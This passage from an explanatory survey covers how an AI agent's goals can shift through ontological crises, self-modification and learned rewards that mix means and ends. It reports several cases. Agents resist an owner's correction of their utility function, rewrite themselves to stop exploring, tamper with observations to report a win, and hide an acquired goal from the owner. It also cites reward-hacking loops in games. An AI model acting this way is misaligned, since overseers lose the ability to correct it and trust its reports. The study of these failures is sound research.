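*U*₁(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t*|*s*) *U*₀(*t*).

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a translation from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of translations lets either model stand in for the other. De Blanc tests a pair as follows:

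1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do.
3. Translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

He makes the same comparison in the other direction, and also checks that the two models predict similar signals. The best pair minimises

Σₓ [ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹),

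where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the starting states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra translation in both signal terms, which makes the tables impossible to multiply. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

De Blanc tested the method on a single example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random translations and made small improvements until it could find no more. Different starts led to different answers, so he kept the best of ten runs. That translation matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old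 third. It matched the middle square with the old second and third squares, with a probability of about one half each.

The table applies this translation to three goals. De Blanc reports only the first, and the others follow from his figures.

| Goal in the four-square model | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
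| Stand on the second square | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Get as far right as possible (0, 1, 2 or 3 points) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The first row agrees with intuition, as de Blanc says. The second row is odd because the agent now prefers a guaranteed place on the middle square to a 40% chance of reaching the second square, although nobody said the middle square was half as good. The 0.5 measures how closely the middle square resembles the old second square, and the method treats this resemblance as a degree of desirability. The middle square would be useless if the owner wanted the agent on the second square because a light switch is there.

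De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true for the two end squares of the five, but an agent that starts with the middle square gets it back only 28% of the time. Translation loses detail when the new model makes distinctions that the old one lacked.

In forum discussions of the paper, one critic worried about this loss. Suppose an agent wants to go as far right as possible along ten squares, then finds that each consists of ten smaller ones. If φ assigns every small square to the large one that contains it, all the small squares within a large one have the same value, and the agent has no reason to move between them. A reply said that φ can blend neighbouring values, as it does in the last row of the table. It is unknown whether the method would do this in the longer corridor. The critic also noted that the evidence for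 a new theory often supplies the translation. For example, special relativity came with a rule for combining velocities, so physicists didn't have to search for a way to relate the new velocities to the old.

In the shop example, better search would not always find the match the owner wants, because the difference she cares about may be missing from the structure of the models. Suppose orders from people and programs look alike in the records and have the same effect on later sales. De Blanc's method would match both kinds of buyer with "customer" and give both full value. This is a reasonable guess if the owner cares about sales, but a bad one if she opened the shop to help her neighbours.

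De Blanc presents the method as a starting point and acknowledges that it is ad hoc and takes too much computation for large models. A faulty translation could also be hard to spot. One forum contributor imagines a robot that collects spare change until a prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function expects coins. Its owner would notice the crash, but if the robot translated its goal slightly wrongly and kept working, she might not notice for a long time.

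### Could an agent keep its old concepts?

Another objection from the forum discussions is that some agents could never have an ontological crisis. Designers might write an agent's hypotheses and utility function in the same vocabulary, so that evidence changes the probabilities of the hypotheses but adds no new terms. The agent would become increasingly confused if the vocabulary were too poor to describe the data, and would otherwise build ever more awkward models from its old concepts. In both cases, the utility function would still apply.

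The shop's agent might conclude that some customers never sleep, order at three in the morning and don't use the front door. An agent limited to classical physics might explain quantum experiments by supposing that an enormous classical computer controls its instruments. The agent would still want to arrange classical atoms, and might come to care about the ones inside that computer.

The objection is correct about these agents, but it doesn't make them safe. They avoid a crisis only because they never check whether their concepts still refer to what their designers meant. De Blanc expects that a practical agent might start with a probability distribution over many ontologies, with its utility function translated into each before the agent is turned on. That agent would not have a crisis either, but a bad translation would do the same damage.

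A neural network learns its internal representations through training instead of getting a list of objects from its designers, and more training can change those representations. If an agent's goal depends on one of them, the goal may come to refer to something else without the agent or its designers ever translating it. The objection therefore doesn't hold for such an agent, but de Blanc's method doesn't directly apply either, because it needs two explicit models to compare.

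Some forum contributors suggest a compromise in which the agent can build any model but must evaluate outcomes in its original concepts. People seem to do something like this when they learn particle physics and still care about friends and furniture. The agent would still have to work out what its new model implies about customers or chairs, so it would need something like φ.

### Old odds and new possibilities

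Economists have studied a milder version of the problem, in which the decision-maker keeps her old concepts and gains new ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) sets out the theory behind the rule for carrying over relative probabilities. The theory starts with the acts a person considers possible and the consequences she can imagine. A state of the world specifies which consequence would follow from each act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence gives nine states, and adding a third act instead gives eight.

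She can also discover that an act and a consequence she already knew about are linked. French doctors in Panama placed the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, but the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease, but assigned zero probability to a connection between them. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't raise a probability from zero, so it could not have taught them about the connection.

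Suppose the shop's agent believes that an order comes from a resident with probability 2/3 and from a tourist with probability 1/3. It then learns that orders can also come from purchasing programs, and gives this a probability of 0.25. Under reverse Bayesianism, the odds between residents and tourists stay at 2 to 1, so the probability of a resident falls to 0.5 and that of a tourist to 0.25. This is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian learning, in which the agent eliminates possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

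Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an assumption about how the agent chooses between bets. If two bets pay the same when the buyer is a program, they differ only in what they pay for residents and tourists, so discovering that buyers can be programs should not change which bet the agent prefers. If this holds for all such bets, the agent's probabilities for residents and tourists must stay in the same ratio.

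The rule does not determine the 0.25. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that if the results of different acts are independent, an agent can use one new probability and its existing ones to calculate the probability of each combination of results. Suppose a sale succeeds with probability 0.4, and the agent discovers that handing out leaflets leads to a fine with probability 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability of a successful sale and a fine is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the agent can work out the other combinations in the same way. The assumption fails if the results share a cause, such as the prevalence of a disease that someone could catch in two ways.

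Chakravarty and colleagues cite experimental evidence from Becker and others consistent with reverse Bayesianism. They also cite Chambers and Hayashi's criticism that the theory doesn't uniquely predict someone's observable choices among the acts open to her when she discovers a new consequence.

### Why the rule leaves values open

Karni and Vierø also assume that the agent ranks gambles over familiar outcomes as it did before. They prove that its new utility function then matches the old one on those outcomes. But its old preferences are compatible with any utility for a new outcome.

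This can decide the fate of the front door. Let an order from a person be worth 1 and an order from a program be worth *v*. If the shop keeps its door, it will receive 40 orders a day from people and 40 from programs. If it becomes a warehouse, it will receive 10 from people and 100 from programs. The door is worth keeping if

40 + 40*v* > 10 + 100*v*,

which means that *v* is less than one half. De Blanc's method would set *v* at 1 if it matched both kinds of buyer with "customer", and the agent would remove the door. Reverse Bayesianism accepts any *v*.

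The agent can't learn *v* from more sales data. It might learn *v* from the owner's instructions or reactions, but only if it treats them as evidence about what she meant, not just about how the shop works.

Later work by Karni and Vierø (2014) covers agents that expect to make discoveries. Such an agent has a belief about how likely it is to find an unknown consequence, and assigns a utility to consequences that it can't yet imagine and that may not exist. This can make it more or less willing to explore. But the agent's general attitude to surprises may not be the right attitude to purchasing programs once it finds them.

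The economic theory also assumes that old consequences never disappear, so it is a poor guide to de Blanc's temperature example, where the new model may contain no atoms. An agent can't preserve its ranking of atomic arrangements if it no longer recognises them as possible outcomes.

### When the old odds should change

Philosophers have argued that reverse Bayesianism sometimes fails even for beliefs. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house when she was supposed to be working late. He suspects an affair. Then another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise party for him, a possibility he had not considered. The odds of an affair relative to an innocent friendship should now fall, because a surprise party would give friends a reason to meet in secret.

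Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule. Mahtani (2020) explains in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that their version keeps the odds between two old possibilities the same if both are incompatible with the new possibilities, or if learning that one of the new possibilities is true would leave those odds unchanged. Neither condition holds for the affair and the friendship, so the restricted rule allows their odds to change.

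Mahtani uses two examples to argue that no restriction of this kind will work. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, the probability that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The unrestricted rule keeps "Bob" and "a tenant" equally likely, which leaves the other tenant with a probability of zero. The restricted rule keeps only the odds between Bob and the landlord, so you could give each of the three people a probability of one third, which seems sensible.

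The second example has the same structure. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on tails instead. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps them equally likely. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.1, heads and the lion get 0.45 each. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion fall to 0.4.

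| | Known alternative | Old case of the other alternative | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, sensible answer | landlord 1/3 | Bob 1/3 | other tenant 1/3 |
| Coin, restricted rule | heads 0.45 | lion 0.45 | Stonehenge 0.1 |
| Coin, sensible answer | heads 0.5 | lion 0.4 | Stonehenge 0.1 |

A rule based only on the old probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities treats the two examples the same way. Mahtani concludes that a theory must also take into account how you were already disposed to treat possibilities you had not thought of. You were disposed to treat the coin as fair whatever its design, but you had no comparable commitment to landlords doing half the singing.

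The shop's agent has the same difficulty. If it had been recording orders from programs as orders from tourists, discovering programs should lower its probability for tourists and leave its probability for residents at 2/3. Reverse Bayesianism would lower both. The agent needs to know how its new categories relate to its old ones before it can apply the rule.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar lesson from Mahtani's cases. He divides the process into two stages. The agent first revises the possibilities it is aware of, then extends its beliefs to them. He concludes that theorists need an account of the first stage before they can state a rule for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary Bayesianism instead. For her, becoming more aware means being able to make finer distinctions among possibilities, so a new possibility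 is always a refinement of an old one. This fits the coin example, where the agent divides tails into two designs. All these proposals are about belief, so the shop could not use them to choose *v*.

### Noticing that a goal has splintered

Stuart Armstrong's *Model splintering* (2020) treats this problem as a common one. It considers what happens when an agent moves from one imperfect model to another and the features that defined its goal no longer coincide. In the shop's early days, whoever placed an order also paid for it and used the goods, so "serve whoever orders" and "serve whoever uses the goods" were the same goal in practice. Now purchasing programs place orders for other people, and the two goals lead to different plans.

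Armstrong suggests that the agent should notice when reasonable extensions of its goal disagree, and then act cautiously or ask for guidance. Suppose better delivery would raise the number of daily orders placed by people from 40 to 45 and the number placed by programs from 40 to 50. This is an improvement for any *v* between 0 and 1, so the agent can go ahead. Removing the door is an improvement only if *v* is more than one half, so the agent should ask the owner first.

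This policy is sensible if the agent considers both extensions. An agent that considers only "serve whoever orders" sees no disagreement and removes the door. Armstrong offers a framework for describing such changes and a research programme, but doesn't prove that an agent will detect every splintering that matters.

### Pointing to something in another model

In the shop, the owner's own concepts define the goal. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that this is true of human values generally. People care about variables in their own world models, such as whether a friend is happy, and often can't observe these variables directly. To serve those values, an AI system needs to find the corresponding variables in its own model. It may not find them even if it predicts well, because two models can predict every sales record equally well while explaining the records with different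 hidden causes.

The new model may have no corresponding variable. For example, someone may want her grandmother's ghost to be happy. One answer from forum discussions is that she can read this as a wish that ghosts be happy if there are any. If she then stops believing in ghosts, she has nothing to do about her wish, and she has no crisis. This works when something turns out not to exist, but it doesn't help the shop's owner, whose customers turned out to be of two kinds. Wentworth's argument identifies what a translation must achieve, but doesn't provide a method for finding one.

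### Concepts that survive a change of model

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell prove that some concepts must carry over to a new world model. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

Suppose the shop has a camera at each end of the street. The old model has a hidden variable, "rain", that meets two conditions:

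- **Redundancy.** Either picture alone shows whether it is raining.
- **Mediation.** For someone who knows whether it is raining, one picture gives no further information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. The new model might describe the air as molecules and have no variable for rain. If its hidden variables also explain everything the two pictures have in common, those variables must determine whether it is raining.

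Once the molecular variables are known, the two pictures are independent of each other. Each picture shows whether it is raining, and the two always agree. Independent sources can always agree only if the answer is already fixed, so the molecular variables must determine whether it is raining. An agent could therefore translate "rain" into the new model.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions are approximately met. For example, if one passer-by in ten enters the shop, the share estimated from records of 1,000 passers-by is typically off by about one percentage point, so either half of a set of 2,000 records nearly determines that share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation. Their result could help explain Demski and Garrabrant's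 observation that goals about tables and chairs survive changes in our theories of physics, since any one of many glimpses of a chair shows that it is there.

The proof assumes that the two models make the same predictions, but an agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts something better. The result is therefore most useful where the old model already predicted well, as classical physics does for furniture. The proof shows only that a translation exists, so the agent still has to find it.

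The concept "the buyer is a person" may not meet the conditions. If a program can imitate a person's timing, spelling and choice of goods, no single record is enough to tell the two apart, so redundancy fails. "Someone placed an order" meets them much more easily, because the payment, the stock list and the delivery note all show it. An agent that kept only the concepts with a guaranteed translation would therefore count orders, even if its owner cared about human buyers.

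## Whether errors can change an agent's final goals

An agent in an ontological crisis has to reinterpret its final goal. An agent whose concepts still fit its world model could also change its goal, for instance by rewriting its own program. Theorists have long argued that a rational agent would refuse to do this. An agent that makes mistakes might not refuse, depending on the kind of mistake.

### The argument for keeping a goal

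The best-known argument is in Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their utility functions unless something counteracts the tendency. In a lecture on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. The agent refuses the new goal because its future self would destroy books for as long as it ran. It judges that outcome by its current love of books, not by the pleasure it would later take in burning them.

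Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent may have a goal about its own stored utility function, such as wanting the stored function to read zero, which it can achieve only by changing the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of a long utility function that it never expects to need. He considers both cases unlikely. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent may gain from giving itself a desire for revenge. For example, a rival might threaten a shop with a price war unless it closes on Saturdays. If the shop's agent visibly rewrites its utility function so that it would punish the rival at almost any cost, the rival has a good reason to drop the threat.

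In the third case, a wrong world model can do lasting harm by changing the agent's final goal. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the rival can read its program. It then adopts a utility function that values revenge, but this deters nobody. Learning the truth later doesn't change the goal back, because the agent will judge a return to its old utility function by the new one, under which giving up revenge is a loss.

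### Three ways to judge a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Each step's utility lies between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

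Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose the shop's agent finds a similar bug. It now scores 0.6 a day on average. After the change it would have no reason to order carefully, and would score 0.2 by its original utility function. Its decision depends on how it evaluates the future:

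| Type of agent | Whose utility function it uses | How it expects to act after the change | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future self's | as it does now | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its own present one | as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its own present one | on the new goal | 6 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, because every future day will then score 1. It would do so even if it foresaw how badly it would order afterwards. The ignorant agent sees no difference between changing its goal and keeping it. The realistic agent keeps its goal, because it foresees the bad orders and counts them as bad.

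Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself, meaning that every later version does as well by the original utility function as the first version would have done in its place. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal agent doesn't modify itself. The new theorem covers all optimal agents, including those that break ties at random. It doesn't require the designer to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make its program faster.

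In the theorem, expected utility is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, which may be false. If the shop's agent puts the chance of rain at 0.3 when it is really 0.4, it will judge every possible successor by the wrong forecast. This error may lead it to pick a successor that orders too many sunglasses, but not one that has stopped caring about customers.

False beliefs about the agent itself are more dangerous. An agent typically has them because its designers built it on the assumption that its actions affect only the outside world. Suppose the shop's agent is clearing disk space and finds the file that stores its utility function. It expects to behave the same with or without the file, so it deletes the file if doing so would speed up tomorrow's order by a second. The agent loses its goal without wanting to change it, because its world model leaves out the file's effect on its future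 behaviour.

If the owner of a realistic agent made a mistake in its original utility function, the agent will resist her attempts to fix it. A designer might make the agent take occasional random actions to discover errors in its world model, but these usually lower expected utility, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop taking them and thereby protect its wrong model as well as its goal. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with what it observes. The chess agent keeps its utility function but might still alter the chess program so that it reports a win.

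### Four kinds of error

A realistic agent of this kind always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, let it make mistakes, and define four kinds:

- **Optimisation.** The agent's choice is worth up to ε less than the best one available, in expected discounted utility from then on.
- **Utility.** The agent's utility for a step differs from the correct utility by at most ε.
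- **Belief.** Whatever has happened and whatever the agent does next, the probability it gives to any set of possible observations is off by at most ε.
- **Discounting.** The agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ\*.

They then ask how much value the agent can lose from step *t* onwards, compared with the best it could do from that point. They don't discount this loss back to the start. The limits are:

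| Error | Largest loss from step *t* onwards |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but never more than 1/(1 − γ) |
| Utility | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Belief | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| Discounting | about (2γ\*ʰ − 1)/(1 − γ\*) |

In the last row, *h* is the number of steps after which the agent gives an outcome half its weight. (The exponent follows the full theorem, because the summary in the paper lacks the minus sign.) For an agent with several errors, the total loss is at most the sum of the losses from each error.

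Only the first limit depends on *t*. Suppose the agent, after rewriting itself several times, will lose δ from step *t* onwards. At the first step, the agent discounts this loss once for each step in between, which reduces it to γᵗ⁻¹δ. An optimisation error of ε allows the agent to overlook any discounted loss up to ε. It can therefore accept any δ up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with *t*.

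With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01 in each case, the limits are as follows.

| Error | Step 1 | Step 21 | Step 41 | Step 61 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Utility | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Belief | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

At first the belief error is by far the most harmful of the three. The optimisation error overtakes it at step 50, and by step 67 the agent can lose everything.

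The belief limit allows for errors that build up during a forecast. If each step adds an error of 0.01, the agent's predictions *j* steps ahead can be off by at most 1 − 0.99ʲ. The sum of these errors over all steps, each weighted by 0.9ʲ, is 0.826, which is the most the agent can misjudge a plan. It can overrate a bad plan and underrate the best plan by that much each, for a total of 1.65. At step 67 the agent makes a fresh forecast from its latest observations, so the limit is the same as at step 1. The utility limit works the same way, with an error of up to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 per plan.

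A constant limit on the loss can still be high. Suppose the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 a day and its owner would use 0.99. The agent can choose a perfect week followed by nothing, or a wasted week followed by perfect days forever. It values these at 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the perfect week, but its owner would value them at 6.8 and 93.2. The largest possible loss under the formula is about 87 out of 100, from the first day onwards.

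### How a small error lets in a large one

Tětek and colleagues show that the optimisation limit is nearly exact by constructing an agent that comes close to it. Each version of the agent chooses between a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, then hands over to the next version. With the numbers above, the first 66 versions choose the good action and all later ones choose the bad action. The total loss, discounted to the first step, is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the allowance of 0.01.

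Heavier discounting makes a total loss possible sooner. An error of 0.01 can allow one by step 9 when γ = 0.5, but only by step 918 when γ = 0.99. This isn't a problem if the owner really cares that little about the future. But designers often discount because long plans take too much computation, and the owner of such an agent may care a great deal about step 67.

The limit also applies to the average loss over possible events. If an event with a probability of one in a thousand occurs at step 1, the agent may already be as bad as possible at step 2. The expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is again within the allowance.

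These examples show that the error limit covers only the agent's first choice. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with one that can't modify itself and whose errors are small in every situation. By definition, that second agent never loses more than 0.01 from any step onwards. But a program that never changes could also be written to choose badly from step 67 on, and its first choice would look just as good. Self-modification is harmful here because it lets the agent replace a program whose errors are always small with one whose errors have no limit. If every successor had to meet the original standard in every situation, the loss would never grow.

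The theorem is also about lost value, and an agent can lose value without changing its goal. A successor that orders badly because it dislikes customers does no worse by this measure than one that is merely careless. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that rewards the agent for following that policy. A theorist can therefore always describe the careless successor as having a new goal, but that description adds nothing to what we know about the successor.

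### How much the model leaves out

Tětek and colleagues list their assumptions and say that their results don't imply that every such agent will do this badly. An agent with a small optimisation error will not adopt a successor that fails completely tomorrow, because that would lose 9 in discounted utility. It can adopt only successors whose failures are small, distant or improbable, and the worst case occurs only if it picks the most harmful of these. Random errors might do much less damage. In environments that the researchers construct, with ε = 0.01, random utility errors lose the agent 0.05 on average, compared with 0.2 in the worst case, and random belief errors lose it 0.11, compared with 1.65. The researchers have no such figure for optimisation errors, but suggest starting from the model of Ortega and colleagues, in which thinking reduces an agent's utility.

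The agent can also change itself in any way at any time, which no present system can do. This strengthens the reassuring results and weakens the alarming one, because an agent with fewer powers has fewer ways to go wrong. Tětek and colleagues reply that an agent acting in a complicated world might gain almost unlimited control over itself in small stages, for example by influencing its operator.

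The theorem about beliefs is reassuring only if the error is small everywhere. With γ = 0.9, a belief error of about 0.11 raises the limit to 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A misspecified model can have much larger errors in places, as the shop's model did for the umbrella display that blocked the door. That model was accurate for every display the agent had tried, but the theorem requires accuracy for every action the agent might take.

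The belief error must also stay small after the agent has changed itself. A change might improve the agent's results today but make it worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin report in *On The Statistical Limits Of Self-improving Agents* that if an agent can keep enlarging the family of models it uses, changes that look useful can leave it unable to learn tasks it could have learned before.

Both theorems also assume that the agent correctly predicts how changes to itself will affect its behaviour. Its belief errors concern only what it will observe in the world, and the world doesn't react to changes in its program. These assumptions exclude an agent that deletes its goal file and one that acquires a taste for revenge to impress a rival. The agent's ontology is also fixed, so its goal always refers to something in its model. The theorems therefore show only that small errors about the outside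 world, expressed in concepts that never change, don't erode a goal over time. Larger errors can still ruin the agent's plans, and errors about the agent itself can change its goal.

Nobody corrects the agent in this model. In practice, an owner could compare the agent's behaviour with the original instructions every 20 steps and restore the first version if the behaviour no longer matched them. With an error of 0.01, the formula gives a maximum loss of only 0.07 by step 20. But the owner would have to detect changes that have had little effect so far, and an agent that had already acquired a new goal would have a reason to hide it.

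### When a means becomes an end

An agent can also end up with the wrong final goal without deciding to change it. A limited agent can't trace every plan through to its final goal, so it stores a value for each useful state. The shop's agent might record that $100 in the till is worth three customers, because of the stock the money can buy. Cash remains a means as long as the agent lowers this value when it learns that its supplier has raised prices. If the agent stops revising the value and collects whatever has a high stored value, it wants cash for its own sake.

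Designers sometimes give an agent the wrong goal on purpose. If the shop's agent plans only one day ahead, it will never train a driver, because training takes time today and helps only later. If a designer gives it a reward for training, it may serve more customers than an agent with the correct goal. Lewis, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues in computer science claim that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of agents with limited computing power. Some biologists explain the human desire for food and play similarly, since both are only indirectly related to passing on genes.

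Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how badly this can turn out. They distinguish a state's reward, what it is worth in itself, from its value, which also includes what is likely to follow. Their example has three states and can be pictured as a shop that depends on large orders. Each day the shop waits, a large order arrives with probability 1/15. Preparing the order costs 1 unit a day and takes at least a day, after which the agent can move on whenever it likes. Delivering the order brings in 20 units, and the shop then waits for the next one.

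| State | Reward | Value, compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a large order | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing it | −1 | 16.8 |
| Delivering it | 20 | 18.9 |

Preparation has a negative reward but a high value, because a delivery comes next. An agent with the correct rewards spends an average of 15 days waiting, one preparing and one delivering. It earns 19 units in 17 days, or 1.12 a day.

Suppose the agent's reward is a mixture of 87% true reward and 13% value. A day of preparation then scores 1.31 and a delivery 19.85. The agent scores (1.31 + 19.85)/17 = 1.24 a day if it delivers its orders, but 1.31 a day if it keeps preparing the same order forever. So it never delivers anything, and the owner loses 1 unit a day, the worst possible result.

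If large orders were a hundred times rarer and a hundred times more valuable, a mixture with about 0.1% value would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst result once the final reward is rare and large enough. They name two conditions that make an environment dangerous in this way:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
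2. Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

If an agent could deliver every day, it would need a much larger error before it preferred preparing over delivering. If preparation always ended after one day, the agent couldn't stay in preparation.

### How an agent learns the wrong reward

The mixture can arise when an agent learns its goal from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes the first will cook more vegetables, while one that assumes the second might look for healthier ice cream.

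Rewards are often learned by showing someone pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which she prefers. The method assumes that she compares only the rewards within each clip. But if one clip ends in preparation and the other in waiting, a shop owner who expects a delivery will prefer the first. The method then assigns a higher reward to preparation itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every pair shows two single steps from the same starting point, the pairs link all the states, and the owner provides unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value apart from a constant. In the example, preparation would then score 16.8 more than waiting. With longer clips, the agent learns a mixture of reward and value.

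Something like this has happened in video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key and finish the level. Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a learned reward, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward was high for climbing, and finishing the level would have ended the game. Hand-written rewards can cause the same problem. In one boat race, the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly. An agent that learned to ride a bicycle earned a reward for getting closer to its destination, and it circled the destination at varying distances without arriving.

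Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist that had learned to value the short exercise could repeat it forever rather than cure the patient, who would then leave and bring in no further reward. The provider would probably notice and fix this fault, but the AI might then come to value some other step toward a cure.

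Their theorem about small errors applies only to the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value. Agents in the games do get stuck at intermediate steps, but these results don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Researchers have begun to test whether language models also hold on to a temporary goal for too long.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how designers can reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The agent gets a bonus for moving to a more valuable state and loses it when it moves back. In the shop, starting to prepare an order would earn a bonus, but further days of preparation would earn nothing more. This works when a designer adds the bonus deliberately, but it doesn't help if the agent has already learned a reward that mixes means and ends, because nobody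 then knows which part to take out.

The agent that prepares forever may have a perfectly accurate world model. It can predict that delivery would bring in 20 units and please the owner, but its reward function scores preparing higher, so correcting its beliefs would not change its behavior.

The owner's beliefs do matter, since they determine which states she regards as promising. The extended version of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) states the result about single steps for any values a person assigns to states, including mistaken ones. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that newspaper advertisements bring in large orders. She will choose days with an advertisement over days without one, and the agent will learn to want advertisements for their own sake. It will go on placing them even if it later finds out that they bring in no orders.

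## Telling a changed goal from a changed belief

Suppose the shop owner's agent keeps placing newspaper advertisements although they bring in no orders. The agent may have come to want advertisements for their own sake, or it may still want customers and wrongly expect the advertisements to attract them. It would buy the same advertisements in either case, so the owner can't tell which is true from its purchases.

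People have the same difficulty with each other. Suppose a woman who used to walk to a café every morning stops going. She may no longer want coffee, or she may think the café has shut. She goes as long as

probability that the café is open × value of a coffee > cost of the walk.

Suppose she walks to the café only if the expected value of going is at least 2 units. If she values a coffee at 5 and is 90% sure that the café is open, the expected value is 4.5 and she goes. She stays at home if the value of a coffee falls to 2, which makes the expected value 1.8, or if her confidence falls to 30%, which makes it 1.5. An observer who sees her stay at home learns only that the expected value has dropped below 2.

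*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. An observer who knows what someone wants can often work out what she believes from her actions. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two could explain its actions.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that the problem goes much further. The paper splits an agent into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a complete rule for acting. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function together explain the agent's behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces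 exactly that behaviour.

Every possible reward function belongs to some pair that passes. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Here are four explanations of the woman's old habit of walking to the café:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Coffee | She picks good means to her goals |
| To avoid coffee | She picks the worst means to every goal |
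| Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She takes whichever action scores highest right now |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. The difficulty is that the observer doesn't know how well she plans. If the observer knew that she always planned perfectly, watching her in enough different environments would reveal her reward function, apart from its scale.

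Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. Suppose the shortest program that generates the woman's behaviour has 10,000 characters. Any pair that explains the behaviour can be turned into a program that generates it by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than 10,000 characters. The pairs in the last two rows of the table are only slightly longer than that, because they consist of the behaviour itself and a few added lines. The pair in the second row is only two minus signs longer than the pair in the first.

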